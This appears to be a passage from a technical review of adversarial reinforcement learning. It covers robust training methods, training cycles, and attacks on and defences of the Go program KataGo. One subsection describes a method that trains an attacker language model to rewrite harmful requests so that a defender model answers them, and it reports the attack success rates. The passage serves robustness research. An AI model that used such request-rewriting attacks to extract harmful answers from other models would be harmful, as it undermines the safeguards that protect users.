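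Huang and colleagues saw an adversary become too strong for the agent to learn a driving task. The agent had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled another car's aggressiveness, and the adversary made three updates for each of the agent's. After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the agent could enter, and from then on the agent learned only to drive into the end of the ramp.

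Their remedy adds a third policy, the *oracle*, which trains in the same conditions and shows what an agent could achieve there. The adversary then maximizes

$$\alpha \times (-\text{agent's return}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{oracle's return}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the usual zero-sum adversary. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the adversary looks for conditions where the agent does much worse than the oracle, so blocking the lane no longer helps it, because the oracle can't merge either. In LunarLander, agents trained with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.5 handled delays best. Those trained at 0.6 and 1 were too cautious, and those trained at 0 were fragile.

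In the highway task, agents trained with the oracle and the Stackelberg update learned to merge and switch straight to the far lane. Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's objective and the update rule at the same time, so this result doesn't show which change helped. The agent also no longer trains against its worst case, but little is lost if no policy can survive that case.

A strong adversary can also make training fail when a good policy does exist. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar studied this in linear-quadratic systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the players' actions, and costs grow with the square of each quantity. These are among the simplest control problems, yet RARL can fail on them if the agent's starting policy is not robust enough.

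A one-dimensional example shows how. Let $x$ be a machine's distance from its target, with $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, where the agent chooses $u$ and the adversary $w$. The agent's cost at each step is $x^2 + u^2 - 4w^2$, so the adversary has to pay for pushing. If the agent plays $u = -kx$ and the adversary plays $w = \ell x$, every step multiplies $x$ by $1-k+\ell$. Starting from $x = 1$, the total cost is

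$$\frac{1 + k^2 - 4\ell^2}{1 - (1-k+\ell)^2},$$

provided that the multiplier stays between −1 and 1.

Without an adversary, $k = 0.5$ has a cost of 1.67 and $k = 0.8$ has a cost of 1.71, so $k = 0.5$ looks slightly better. An adversary of this kind can raise the cost of $k = 0.8$ only to about 1.77, but the cost of $k = 0.5$ grows without limit as $\ell$ approaches 0.5, because the multiplier approaches 1 and the machine stops returning to its target. An adversary that only follows its gradient will move $\ell$ toward 0.5, and the agent will start its next turn with a machine that is out of control.

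Zhang, Hu and Başar also proved that if the agent starts from a policy that is already robust in this sense, a version of RARL with two nested loops reaches the optimum and keeps the system stable throughout training. The proof applies only to linear-quadratic systems, and the robots in MuJoCo are not linear. But for those robots too, it probably helps to make sure the agent can withstand the adversary before letting the adversary train at full strength.

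### A gradually more rational adversary

A curriculum does this by starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it as the agent improves. One way is to raise the maximum force. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, allow the full force from the start but make the adversary choose its pushes almost at random at first. Their method, QARL, adds a bonus for randomness to the adversary's objective, so that its ideal policy becomes

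$$\mu(b \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-J(s,b)/\alpha\big),$$

where $J(s,b)$ is the agent's return after the adversary takes action $b$, and the *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in Huang's formula.) When both players choose in this way, their equilibrium is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a concept economists use for people who usually, but not always, pick the better option.

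Against the rock-paper-scissors agent, the temperature changes the adversary's play as follows.

| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Adversary's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 29% | 44% | 27% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1% | 0.29 |

As the temperature approaches 0, the adversary becomes the exact best response and earns 0.3.

QARL lowers the temperature automatically. It draws temperatures from a probability distribution and, after each round, moves this distribution as far towards zero as it can in a small step that keeps the agent's expected return above a chosen minimum. If the agent performs poorly, the temperature stays the same or rises again.

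Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. In one test they trained an adversary against the frozen agent, and in another they removed the adversary and changed physical properties such as mass and friction. The figures are percentage differences from SAC, a standard learning method run without an adversary.

| Method | Against an adversary trained on the frozen agent | With changed physics |
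|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with noise added to the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises automatically | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Rationality rises automatically (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both methods use the same kind of automatic curriculum but differ in what it controls. QARL may do better because its agents face full-strength pushes early in training, while the adversary still aims them badly. In a maze with a side wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor itself with one leg and withstood wind four times as strong as in training.

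A later comparison casts some doubt on the size of the gain. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran both methods on four of these tasks with five seeds. Against further-trained adversaries, RARL averaged 258 and QARL 254 on Walker-Run, 153 and 145 on Hopper-Stand, and 268 and 293 on Cheetah-Run. Their averages on the pole-balancing task were almost equal. The spread between seeds was larger than any of these differences.

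Wu and colleagues trace much of the instability to adversaries that keep attacking a robot that is already falling. In their experiments with RARL, the walking robot spent much of its training near the ground, where it learned little about walking. Their method, RACER, adds a risk score to the agent's reward before reversing the sign for the adversary. The score is high when, for instance, the robot's torso is too low, so the adversary loses reward by keeping the robot in such states. On Walker-Run, training went best when the adversary eased off in risky states, less well when it ignored the risk, and worst when it attacked harder in those states.

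SAC trains two networks to estimate future reward and uses the lower estimate as a precaution. Under attack, the two estimates grow further apart, and always using the lower one makes the agent too pessimistic. RACER therefore also penalizes large differences between them.

RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but the evidence is weak. Its lead over QARL on Walker-Run was 46 points, with a standard error of about 30. A coefficient of 0.001 on the disagreement penalty lowered the scores on all four tasks, while both 0.01 and 0.0001 raised them, which looks more like noise than a real pattern. The SAC agents faced no adversary in the final test, although Wu and colleagues could have trained one against them just as easily. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the test how much training with an adversary helped.

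### What taking turns costs

Alternating training roughly doubles the number of games, because each player needs its own. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that ATLA takes 10 million steps on three MuJoCo tasks and 20 million on Ant, twice as many as PPO alone. Methods such as SAC need fewer games because they reuse stored ones, but this works poorly with alternating training, because the adversary has to be trained against the current agent and the stored games show how earlier versions behaved.

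For false sensor readings, Nakanishi and colleagues found a way to avoid training the adversary separately. SAC already estimates $Q(s,a)$, the agent's future return after action $a$ in state $s$. A false reading $\hat s$ does harm only by changing the agent's action, so its effect is

$$V(s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\,Q(s,a),$$

leaving out SAC's own bonus for randomness. The program can calculate this without playing any games. The adversary then picks false readings with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha)$, the same form as in QARL. The table compares one version of this method, VALT-SOFT, with three others. It gives the lowest average reward under any attack and, in brackets, the millions of steps in training.

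| Task | ATLA with PPO | SAC agent and PPO adversary in turn | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 (10) | 1,823 (6) | 2,026 (1) | 3,584 (1) |
| Hopper | 1,806 (10) | 3,198 (5.5) | 2,947 (0.5) | 2,986 (0.5) |
| Walker2d | 2,359 (10) | 1,343 (6.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 4,981 (1.5) |
| Ant | 2,408 (20) | −354 (13) | 68 (3) | 2,757 (3) |

VALT-SOFT matched or beat ATLA on every task while using between a twentieth and about a seventh as many steps. The version with a SAC agent and a separate adversary did worse on three tasks despite using far more steps than VALT-SOFT. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the agent and adversary are hard to keep in balance. On Walker2d, however, the smoothness penalty alone did slightly better than VALT-SOFT, so training with an adversary doesn't always improve results.

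The shortcut works only if the adversary acts solely through the agent's own choices. A Go opponent changes the board directly, so we can't use an estimate that covers only the agent's actions to work out what would have happened if the opponent had moved differently. Such games still require training an adversary.

### Attackers and defenders made of language

Researchers now train language models in a similar way. Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, pair an attacker model with a defender model. The attacker rewrites harmful requests so that the defender might answer them, and the defender learns to respond safely. A frozen GPT-4 scores each exchange from 1 to 10 for how harmful the answer is, how responsible it is, and how well the rewritten request keeps its original meaning. The rewards are

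$$r_{\text{attacker}} = \tfrac12(\text{harm} + \text{consistency}), \qquad r_{\text{defender}} = \tfrac12(10 - \text{harm} + \text{responsibility}).$$

The game isn't quite zero-sum. Without the consistency score, the attacker could drift towards requests that have little to do with the original one. Without the responsibility score, the defender could do well by refusing everything.

In each round, the attacker searches for requests that work against the current defender, and both models then learn from the results by reinforcement learning. This is closer to simultaneous updating than RARL is, because both models update before either trains against the other's new version. To compensate, the training data also include exchanges between the latest attacker and the previous defender, and old attacks that still work after the defender's update.

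These additions seem to help. Leaving out the exchanges with the previous defender raised the attack success rate against the finished defender by 6.0%, and leaving out the surviving attacks raised it by 5.0%. Li and Song report that attacks succeeded against their defender 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 11.9% for the best rival method. Their attacker outperformed eight other methods on all six combinations of model and test set, with success rates between 78% and 95%.

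The success rate is the average of two measures, the share of answers that contain no standard refusal phrase and the share that GPT-4o classifies as harmful. GPT-4o was not used in training, but it is closely related to GPT-4, which was, so the two may misjudge the same answers. The 8.8% is also an average over attacks, whereas a determined attacker would use whichever works best.

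## Why can training in turn go round in circles?

Each turn of alternating training improves one player against the other's current policy, but not necessarily against other policies. In some games, the two players can alternate forever without the agent becoming any harder to beat.

In rock-paper-scissors, training in turn goes round in circles even when every turn lasts long enough to find an exact best response. If the agent starts with rock, the adversary learns paper. The agent then learns scissors, the adversary rock, the agent paper and the adversary scissors, so after three rounds the agent returns to rock. Every new policy beats the one it trained against, but the agent's exploitability is 1 in every round, which is the maximum in this game.

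Longer training can't stop the cycling, because each player already finds a perfect response to the other's policy. The cycling continues because each response is as predictable as the policy it beats.

### Small steps go round too

Policy-gradient methods take small steps instead of jumping to a best response. Matching pennies is a simple game for checking whether this makes them settle at an equilibrium. Each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ be the agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and $y$ the same for the adversary. The agent's expected payoff is $xy$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, and the agent's exploitability is $|x|$, because the adversary's best response gives the agent an expected payoff of $-|x|$.

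The agent raises $xy$ by moving $x$ in the direction of $y$, and the adversary lowers it by moving $y$ against the direction of $x$. If both take a step of size $h$ at the same time, then

$$x' = x + hy, \qquad y' = y - hx, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore takes the players further from the equilibrium. With $h = 0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% a step, so the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. It keeps growing until the probabilities reach their limits. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. Infinitely small steps would carry the players along a circle, but a step of any nonzero length follows the tangent and ends outside the circle.

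If the players take turns, the adversary responds to the agent's new value, so $y' = y - hx'$. Since $y' + hx' = y$ and $x' - hy = x$,

$$x'^2 + y'^2 + hx'y' = x'^2 + y'y = x'x + y^2 = x^2 + y^2 + hxy.$$

The quantity $x^2 + y^2 + hxy$ never changes. For any $h$ below 2, the points with the same value of this quantity form an ellipse around the equilibrium, and for small $h$ the ellipse is almost a circle. From $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and their distance from it stays between 0.49 and 0.51. Bailey and colleagues prove a general version for strategies with any number of dimensions and no limits on their size. In that setting, from almost every starting point, the players return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often.

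The agent passes through $x = 0$, where no opponent can exploit it, twice in each circle. It doesn't stop there because $y$ is near 0.5 or −0.5 at those points, so the agent can still gain by continuing to change $x$.

Giving the adversary larger steps makes the agent's swings smaller. With step sizes $h_x$ and $h_y$, the constant quantity is $x^2/h_x + y^2/h_y + xy$. Suppose the agent's step size is 0.01 and the adversary's is 1. From $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$, the adversary reaches its limit of $y = -1$ in three steps and stays there while the agent slowly moves $x$ down to 0. They then circle, with $y$ swinging between about −1 and 1 but $x$ only between about −0.1 and 0.1. The agent never settles, but its exploitability falls from 0.5 to at most about 0.1. This fits the theorem of Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich from the previous section, which favours a fast adversary.

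*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) finds two phases in rock-paper-scissors when the players take turns updating their strategies. At first, the strategies run into the boundary where the probability of a move reaches zero, and each collision shrinks their orbit. Once the orbit no longer touches the boundary, it stops shrinking and the players keep circling.

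### The average settles, the latest policy doesn't

The average of the agent's policies does approach the equilibrium. In matching pennies, each of the adversary's turns subtracts $h$ times the agent's current $x$ from $y$. Adding up $T$ turns gives

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_T}{T} = \frac{y_0 - y_T}{hT}.$$

In the example with $h = 0.1$ for both players, $y_0$ is 0 and $y_T$ stays roughly between −0.5 and 0.5. After 1,000 steps the average $x$ is therefore within about 0.005 of the equilibrium, while the latest $x$ still swings between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling the number of steps halves this bound. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves the same rate for networks of many players, also by using the cyclic motion.

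When training cycles, one option is to use the average policy instead of the latest one. This isn't simple with a neural network. Savcı (2026) points out in *GARIP* that deep reinforcement learning usually keeps the last network. Averaging the weights of several saved networks also doesn't average their policies.

Suppose a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, plays matching pennies, and $x = ab$ is its probability of showing heads minus its probability of showing tails. One saved version has $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, so $x = 1$ and it always shows heads. Another has $a = -0.5$ and $b = 2$, so $x = -1$ and it always shows tails. Averaging the two policies gives $x = 0$, which no opponent can exploit. Averaging the weights instead gives $a = 0.75$ and $b = 1.25$, so $x \approx 0.94$. That network shows heads 97% of the time and loses almost every game to an opponent who shows tails.

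Keeping all the saved networks and picking one at random before each game is a reliable way to play the average policy. Averaging the weights may still work for versions saved close together, because a network's policy changes almost linearly over small changes in its weights. Versions from opposite sides of a cycle are too far apart to rely on this approximation.

Training can also cycle when the players are nonlinear networks. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games in which each player chooses between two strategies with a probability that is a nonlinear function of many parameters. From suitable starting points, gradient play with infinitely small steps still conserves a kind of energy, as a frictionless pendulum does.

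### Transitive and cyclic parts

Whether taking turns leads to progress depends a great deal on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average result of agent $v$ against agent $w$. Their definition of *transitive* is stricter than the one in the first section, because it also fixes the size of each win. Every agent has a rating $f$, and

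$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In such a game, the highest-rated agent does best against every opponent, so it doesn't matter whom an agent trains against. In a *cyclic* game, each agent's results average zero over all opponents, so any gain against some opponents comes with losses against others.

The split is easy to calculate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, takes an agent's average result against the whole population as its rating. The differences between ratings are the transitive part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. Suppose three saved versions of an agent play each other. Version 2 beats version 1 by 0.5 a game and version 3 beats version 2 by 0.5, but version 1 beats version 3 by 0.2. With one row and one column per version, the results split into

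$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0.2\\0.5&0&-0.5\\-0.2&0.5&0\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.1&-0.2\\0.1&0&-0.1\\0.2&0.1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.4&0.4\\0.4&0&-0.4\\-0.4&0.4&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

The row averages on the left are the ratings: −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Judged by these ratings, the versions improve steadily and version 3 should beat version 1 by 0.2, but it actually loses by 0.2. The cyclic part accounts for 89% of the sum of the squared results.

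These numbers depend on the pool as much as on the game. With three copies of version 1 in the pool instead of one, version 2 would have the highest rating. A small pool can also hide a cycle, because the results between versions 1 and 2 alone look transitive. The numbers also depend on the scale used. Win rates level off near 100%, so even results that fit the Elo model exactly leave a small cyclic remainder. Converting the win rates to log odds removes it.

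An agent and its adversary often can't swap roles. In RARL, for example, one controls a robot and the other controls the forces that push it. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to any two-player game. The transitive part is then a number for the agent plus a number for the adversary. Matching pennies has no transitive part, because every value of $x$ averages zero against heads and tails. A walking robot's game is probably closer to fully transitive, since a robot with good balance does better than a clumsy one wherever the adversary pushes.

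Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) predicts that games of skill have their longest cycles among fairly weak players, though not among the very weakest. Two later papers offer some support. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most non-transitivity in the middle of the range of skill. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) reports that results between 888 policies from AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, broadly fit the predicted pattern. If the prediction is right, training in turn may go round in circles for a while and then start to make progress. But few if any of the players in these two studies trained to beat one particular opponent, as KataGo's adversaries did.

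### Why the reward curve can't show a cycle

A *cross-play table* gives the results of every saved agent against every saved adversary. The table below covers the first four rounds of the best-response cycle from the start of this section, and each cell shows the agent's payoff.

| | Adversary 1 (paper) | Adversary 2 (rock) | Adversary 3 (scissors) | Adversary 4 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (rock) | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
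| Agent 2 (scissors) | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Agent 3 (paper) | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 (rock) | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Each adversary trained against the agent with the same number, so it wins on the diagonal. Each agent after the first trained against the previous adversary, so it wins just to the left of the diagonal. The fourth row repeats the first, which shows the cycle.

The reward curve contains only the diagonal and the cells next to it. It is +1 at the end of each of the agent's turns and −1 at the end of each of the adversary's. The curve would look the same if both players were improving rapidly and each turn were long enough for one to overtake the other.

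A flat curve is also hard to interpret, because both sides may be improving. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. Their scores against each other stayed fairly stable because each side's progress mostly cancelled the other's. In matches between robots from every 10,000th generation and opponents from earlier and later generations, later robots generally did better, even against opponents from generations after their own.

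Ratings can mislead in the opposite direction, by showing progress where there is none. Suppose an agent's versions go round a cycle of three, so that the fourth is identical to the first. Each version wins 76% of its games against the one before, which is worth about 200 Elo points. Ratings based only on matches between neighbouring versions would then put the fourth version about 600 points above the first.

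Researchers in evolutionary robotics met this problem long before deep reinforcement learning. According to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), in 1998 Nolfi and Floreano ran what they called a "master tournament", testing the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. They concluded that competing populations can cycle instead of improving.

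Reducing such a tournament to one score per player hides any cycle. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents and another that beats 498. The first gets the higher score even if it loses to the second. The paper instead uses a "dominance tournament", which adds a new strategy to a list only if it beats every strategy already there. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock gains paper and then stops growing, since scissors loses to rock. A list that keeps growing is therefore good evidence of progress.

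### Cycling, forgetting and overfitting

An agent can lose to an old adversary without cycling. The table below lists what to look for in cross-play results and a further test for each case.

| What is happening | Cross-play results | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Later agents do at least as well against every old adversary, and new adversaries win less | A fresh adversary should also win less against later agents |
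| Cycling | Results against old adversaries repeatedly rise and fall, and late rows resemble early ones | More rounds of training should repeat the pattern |
| Forgetting | Results against old adversaries get worse and don't recover | A copy that trains against old and new adversaries together should do well against both |
| Overfitting to the current adversary | The agent beats the adversary it has just met and loses to most others | A second adversary with the same training but a different seed should beat the agent |
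| Stalling | Rows are nearly identical, and the agent keeps losing | An agent with a different starting point may do better |

Cycling and forgetting are easy to confuse because both involve losing an old skill. An agent that always plays scissors can't keep its earlier win rate against scissors-players, because no move beats both scissors and paper. A robot that learns to withstand pushes from the left and then falls over when pushed from the right has probably just forgotten how to handle pushes from the right, since one policy could handle both. Cycling can also occur together with forgetting or with overfitting, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle above.

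The players can also stall at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give an example in which the agent chooses $\theta$, the adversary chooses $\omega$, and the agent's payoff is $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$. The agent can secure 0 by choosing $\theta = 0$. But at $\theta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, the agent's payoff is −0.25 and both gradients are zero. The adversary has found its best response, while the agent is at the worst possible value of $\theta$ against it and gets no signal to move. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient play with infinitely small steps ends at such a point whenever $\theta\omega$ starts above 0.5.

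### Cycling in deep reinforcement learning

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, document a clear case with neural networks. The game is ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which players can see the last three rounds and the higher total wins. They trained an agent with PPO against its own latest copy for 12,800 games, saving it after each of 100 updates, and then played 30 games for each entry in the cross-play table.

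Each version tended to beat the one just before it, so the agent seemed to be improving when judged only against its latest opponent. But across the whole table, almost every version alternated between winning and losing against both earlier and later versions. Hernandez and colleagues also treated the table as a game in which a player picks one of the 100 versions, and calculated its equilibrium. If the agent had improved steadily, the equilibrium would have put all the probability on the last version. Instead, many versions shared the highest probability, about 3% each.

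Random play is an equilibrium in this game, and a network with random parameters probably plays almost at random. Training therefore seems to have started near an optimal policy and moved away from it, as the simultaneous steps did in matching pennies.

The saved versions were more useful together than separately. Hernandez and colleagues compared whole sets of versions from different training methods, with each side using its best mix of versions. The set from plain self-play did at least as well as the others. They suggest that self-play quickly went through policies resembling rock, paper and scissors, which can be mixed to form almost any policy for this game.

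They also tried methods that train against stored opponents, and two of these runs failed in other ways. An agent that practised only against the more recent half of its earlier versions usually beat those versions but lost to slightly older ones, so it had overfitted to its training opponents. In a run with another method, versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26, and the losses got worse as training went on, which looks more like forgetting.

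The evidence has limits. The table comes from a single run, though Hernandez and colleagues say it is typical of many. With 30 games per entry, a measured win rate has a standard error of about nine points, so only patterns across many entries mean much. The game is also one where we would expect cycling.

A full table also takes many games to fill. One hundred versions form 4,950 pairs, so playing 30 games per pair takes 148,500 games, almost 12 times as many as the training itself. Saving only 20 versions would cut this to 5,700 games but could miss a short cycle. If the policies repeat every three updates and the tester saves every third version, all the saved versions are the same.

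There is less evidence for larger games. *JiangJun* reports an example of non-transitive results between training checkpoints of an AlphaZero program for Xiangqi. Savcı, an independent researcher, trained agents by plain self-play in several board games and tested them at different stages of training against new adversaries. In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, the adversaries' win rate fell from 52% to 28%, which suggests real progress. In Connect Four it fell only from 90% to 82%, and in Hex it stayed at 93%.

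Savcı attributes the Connect Four result to cycling and the Hex result to the game being too hard for this learning method. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't distinguish them using the win rates, because a fresh adversary will beat an agent that cycles about as easily as one that has hardly learned anything. Matches between saved versions of the agent could show which is happening.

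## Does retraining against an adversary remove the weakness?

Retraining an agent against a known adversary usually stops that adversary, but a new adversary can then learn to beat the retrained agent. This has happened with simulated robots and Go programs. In Go, most of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

### Fine-tuning the runner

The simplest remedy is to train the agent against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in You Shall Not Pass, where the humanoid runner fell over when its opponent lay on the ground. They froze the adversary and *fine-tuned* the runner, continuing its training from its existing parameters. One copy played only the adversary, while a second played either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game.

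Both copies learned to cope with the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the copy trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. The copy trained against mixed opponents forgot less, though the normal blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may rely on cues that help against normal opponents but are easy for an adversary to manipulate. If so, a runner that learns to ignore these cues will do worse in normal games.

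Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each copy. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Gleave and colleagues conclude that retraining seems to protect against attacks that merely confuse the runner, and they hoped that repeating it would protect against a wider range of attacks. But the runner's worst known result was no better than before, and the evidence comes from one agent after one round of retraining.

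### What would count as success in Go?

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences on a much larger scale in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, published at AAAI 2025). They chose Go because it ought to favour the defender. KataGo is far stronger than any human in normal games, an adversary can make only legal moves, and a Go program doesn't have to give up playing strength to become robust. They also had a clear first target because Wang and colleagues had already found the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of KataGo's stones.

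Tseng and colleagues set three standards for robustness. A program is *human-robust* if it never loses through a blunder that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. It has high *training-compute robustness* if an adversary needs a lot of computing power to learn to beat it. It has high *inference-compute robustness* if its results against an adversary improve quickly when it searches more. They compared this improvement with how quickly more search improves the program's results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

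They trained the test adversaries with Wang's method, which predicts the frozen agent's moves using the agent's own network. The adversaries always played with 600 visits per move. Most started from an existing adversary instead of random parameters, and the compute figures below include that earlier training.

### Hand-made positions in KataGo's training

The first defence has been in use since December 2022. KataGo's creator, David Wu, starts a small share of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share was about 0.08% at first and rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring shapes. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so it learns how they turn out without playing the adversary.

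Retraining worked well against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website, reports that the May 2023 KataGo network, playing without search, beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against this network. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

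Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. The one from December 2023 had received about 3.3 times as much of this special training as the May 2023 network, and the one from May 2024 about 4.7 times as much.

| KataGo network | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
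| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, with a distinctive shape inside the ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift attack was new. It uses the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, which would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

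This attack works when KataGo uses 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman. It fails when KataGo searches much more deeply.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the 2023 adversary against this network, and it learned to capture a bigger, oblong ring. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days of work on a single V100 graphics processor), or about 0.7% of the compute used to train the KataGo network. Anyone who already has one cyclic adversary can therefore make another with relatively little compute.

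The win rate was still rising when they stopped, so 56% at 65,536 visits may understate what this attack can achieve.

KataGo also began releasing larger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because their software would have needed more engineering work. A brief literature search found no test from 2025 or 2026 that trained a new adversary against a newer KataGo network. The current networks may be more robust, but a good record against the published adversaries would not show that they are.

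### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only attacks that somebody has already noticed. The second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, automatically repeats the search for new attacks. It alternates between training the Go network and training the adversary, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and Wang's original cyclic adversary.

In each round, Tseng and colleagues first trained the agent, which played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The agent learns from both sides' moves in self-play, so each of those games provides about twice as much training data, and games against the adversary made up roughly 10% of the data. In preliminary experiments, shares of at least 20% often weakened the agent's normal play, while shares of 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

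When the agent's win rate stopped rising, the researchers froze the agent and fine-tuned the adversary against it. The adversary trained until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its compute budget. Agent 1 trained against the original adversary, adversary 1 trained against agent 1, and so on up to agent 9. The researchers trained adversary 9 only to test agent 9.

They also trained two held-out adversaries against agent 9, without using any earlier agents. One started from an early version of Wang's adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and the other started from the finished version.

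| Adversary | Agent 9's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary 9, continued from adversary 8 | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Adversary 9, continued from adversary 8 | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Held-out, from the early version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Held-out, from the early version | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Held-out, from the finished version | 512 | 91% | 9% |
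| Held-out, from the finished version | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All three adversaries learned to capture rings. The first held-out adversary leaves many of its stones open to capture on the next move. Capturing any of them would save the ring, but agent 9 connects its own stones instead and loses the whole group.

The agent's total in this table includes the compute for KataGo's original training and for all the adversaries it practised against. Adversary 9's share also includes the eight rounds before it. Its last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the agent's total.

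### The cross-play table shows progress

Tseng and colleagues played the agents from all the rounds against all the adversaries. With 16 or more visits, each agent generally beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. These results don't fit the agent cycling between old weaknesses or forgetting how to beat earlier adversaries.

One likely reason the agent improved against earlier adversaries is that its training data always included games from every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but without those games the agent might have forgotten old attacks. The adversaries did not keep their old data, yet later adversaries could generally beat earlier agents too.

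The agent's main problem was poor generalisation to new versions of the attack. The rings varied in size and position between rounds, as did the group of the adversary's stones inside them. Adversary 2 built a very large inner group, adversaries 7 and 8 built groups involving repeated captures, and adversary 9 settled on a small diamond. Despite these differences, a human player who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all by capturing the inner group before the adversary captures the ring.

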